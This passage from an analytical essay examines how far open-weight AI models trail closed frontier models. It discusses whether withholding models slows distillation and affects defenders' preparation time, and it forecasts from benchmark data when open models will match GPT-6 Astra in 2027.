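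Companies also have models the public has heard little about. thezvi explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 is a variant of what METR calls Model 3, and that Anthropic already has a Model 4 in-house. The early version of Model 3 that METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

The lag is longer if it is counted from the day a model first exists, because it then includes the time the company held the model before release. SemiAnalysis estimates that the model behind Fable 5 was held for 114 days, which would extend the average lag of five months to almost nine. The longer figure is the right one for questions such as how far ahead of the public a company's own staff are.

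Defenders' preparation time starts on the day they get access to a model. If a model spends four months inside a company, the lag measured from its first existence grows by four months, but defenders get no extra time to prepare. Giving vetted defenders access during those months would lengthen their preparation window without speeding anything up. They couldn't use all of the 114 days, because the company still has to finish and test the model, but even two months would be a large addition to a five-month window.

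### Does withholding a model deny followers a teacher?

Open developers can't distil a model they have no access to, so withholding one should slow them down. If pass-through is 0.5, holding back every new closed model for three more months delays open models by a month and a half. Defenders with early access gain a month and a half to prepare before open models catch up. Defenders who have to wait for the public release lose a month and a half, because the closed model reaches them three months later while open models are delayed by only half that.

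Mythos Preview is the best test so far of whether withholding a model lengthens the lag, and withholding it made no visible difference. Z.ai could not simply buy access to the model, yet GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on Anthropic's exploit test within four to five months. GLM-5.2 had needed about as long to match models that anyone could use.

I would treat this as weak evidence. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5, which showed a similar jump in hacking ability, in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Z.ai may have had another model to learn from. Epoch's wider set of hacking tests also puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, which is consistent with some delay.

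Restricting only the dangerous functions probably keeps little from followers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives Fable 5.2 a score of 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1. Finding and exploiting software flaws depends heavily on programming skill, which followers can learn from Fable's answers if they get past the defences against distillation. They then have to add the hacking practice themselves, which Moonshot chose not to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

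Withholding a whole model should work better, but it rarely lasts. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes an OpenAI researcher announcing in late November that GPT-6.2 Astra was available for $20 a month. This was within two months of the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so followers waited weeks longer for a better model to distill.

A company can also keep using a model that it withholds from the public. METR's estimate that AI has made Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast refers to Model 4, which Anthropic hasn't released. If Model 4 helps Anthropic build a stronger public model next year, open developers will learn from that model instead. Withholding a model therefore only delays the effect of a faster frontier on open models, unless the company withholds the later models too.

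### A forecast for 2027

On 22 June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking lag on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin had little confidence in this forecast because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had been flat at just under five months. On 3 December, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's count. The flat average was the better guide, although Raschka used a different index.

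The fixed-lag rule gives a similar forecast for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167 on the ECI when OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026.

| Assumed lag | Where the figure comes from | Open models match GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI, near-ties count as matches | 3 January 2027 |
| 6 months | Epoch AI, open model must score higher | 3 March 2027 |
| 8 months | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3 May 2027 |

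March is the best single guess, since six months is the better estimate of the typical lag. The forecast is fair only if the weights can be downloaded and both scores come from the same edition of the index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* already gives Astra 166 instead of 167, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The frontier usually gains one point in about 24 days.

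The best open model in Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6, and Kimi K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5 in July. If open models keep improving at their average rate of 14.4 points a year, projecting from either score has them reaching 166 in about the third week of April 2027, seven and a half months after Astra.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may be ahead of that schedule. On Raschka's index it matched Fable 5.1, which is only two ECI points below Astra. But an ECI score of 164 in November would mean open models had gained 8.5 points in 100 days, about twice their usual speed, so its true score is probably lower. K3.1 Pro is also 18 points behind Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to private tests. A match in January is possible but would surprise me.

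We would learn almost nothing from a match a month or two early or late, because the lag has varied between one and nine months since mid-2024. If no open model has reached Astra's score by early June 2027, the lag will be longer than at any time in that period. Even then, the cause might be the November restrictions on chips and distillation rather than a faster frontier. American open developers such as Amazon don't face those restrictions, so if their models stayed about six months behind while Chinese models fell further behind, the restrictions would be the likelier explanation.

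The score gap on the day of the match would also help to tell the rules apart. The frontier has already moved on, since Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places those two models at the top of the ECI. Suppose that the frontier has moved at 30 points a year, double its usual speed, since September. The three rules then predict:

- With a fixed gap of 8 points, open models match Astra around 9 December 2026, when the best closed model is at about 174.
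- With a fixed lag of six months, they match it in March 2027, when the best closed model is at about 181.
- At their own speed, they match it in April 2027, when the best closed model is at about 185.

The last two dates are too close together for one release to show which is right, but the gap between them will be wider at later levels. At 30 points a year, the frontier would reach about 196 in September 2027. Open models would get there in March 2028 if the lag stayed at six months, and around May 2029 if they kept improving at their own rate.
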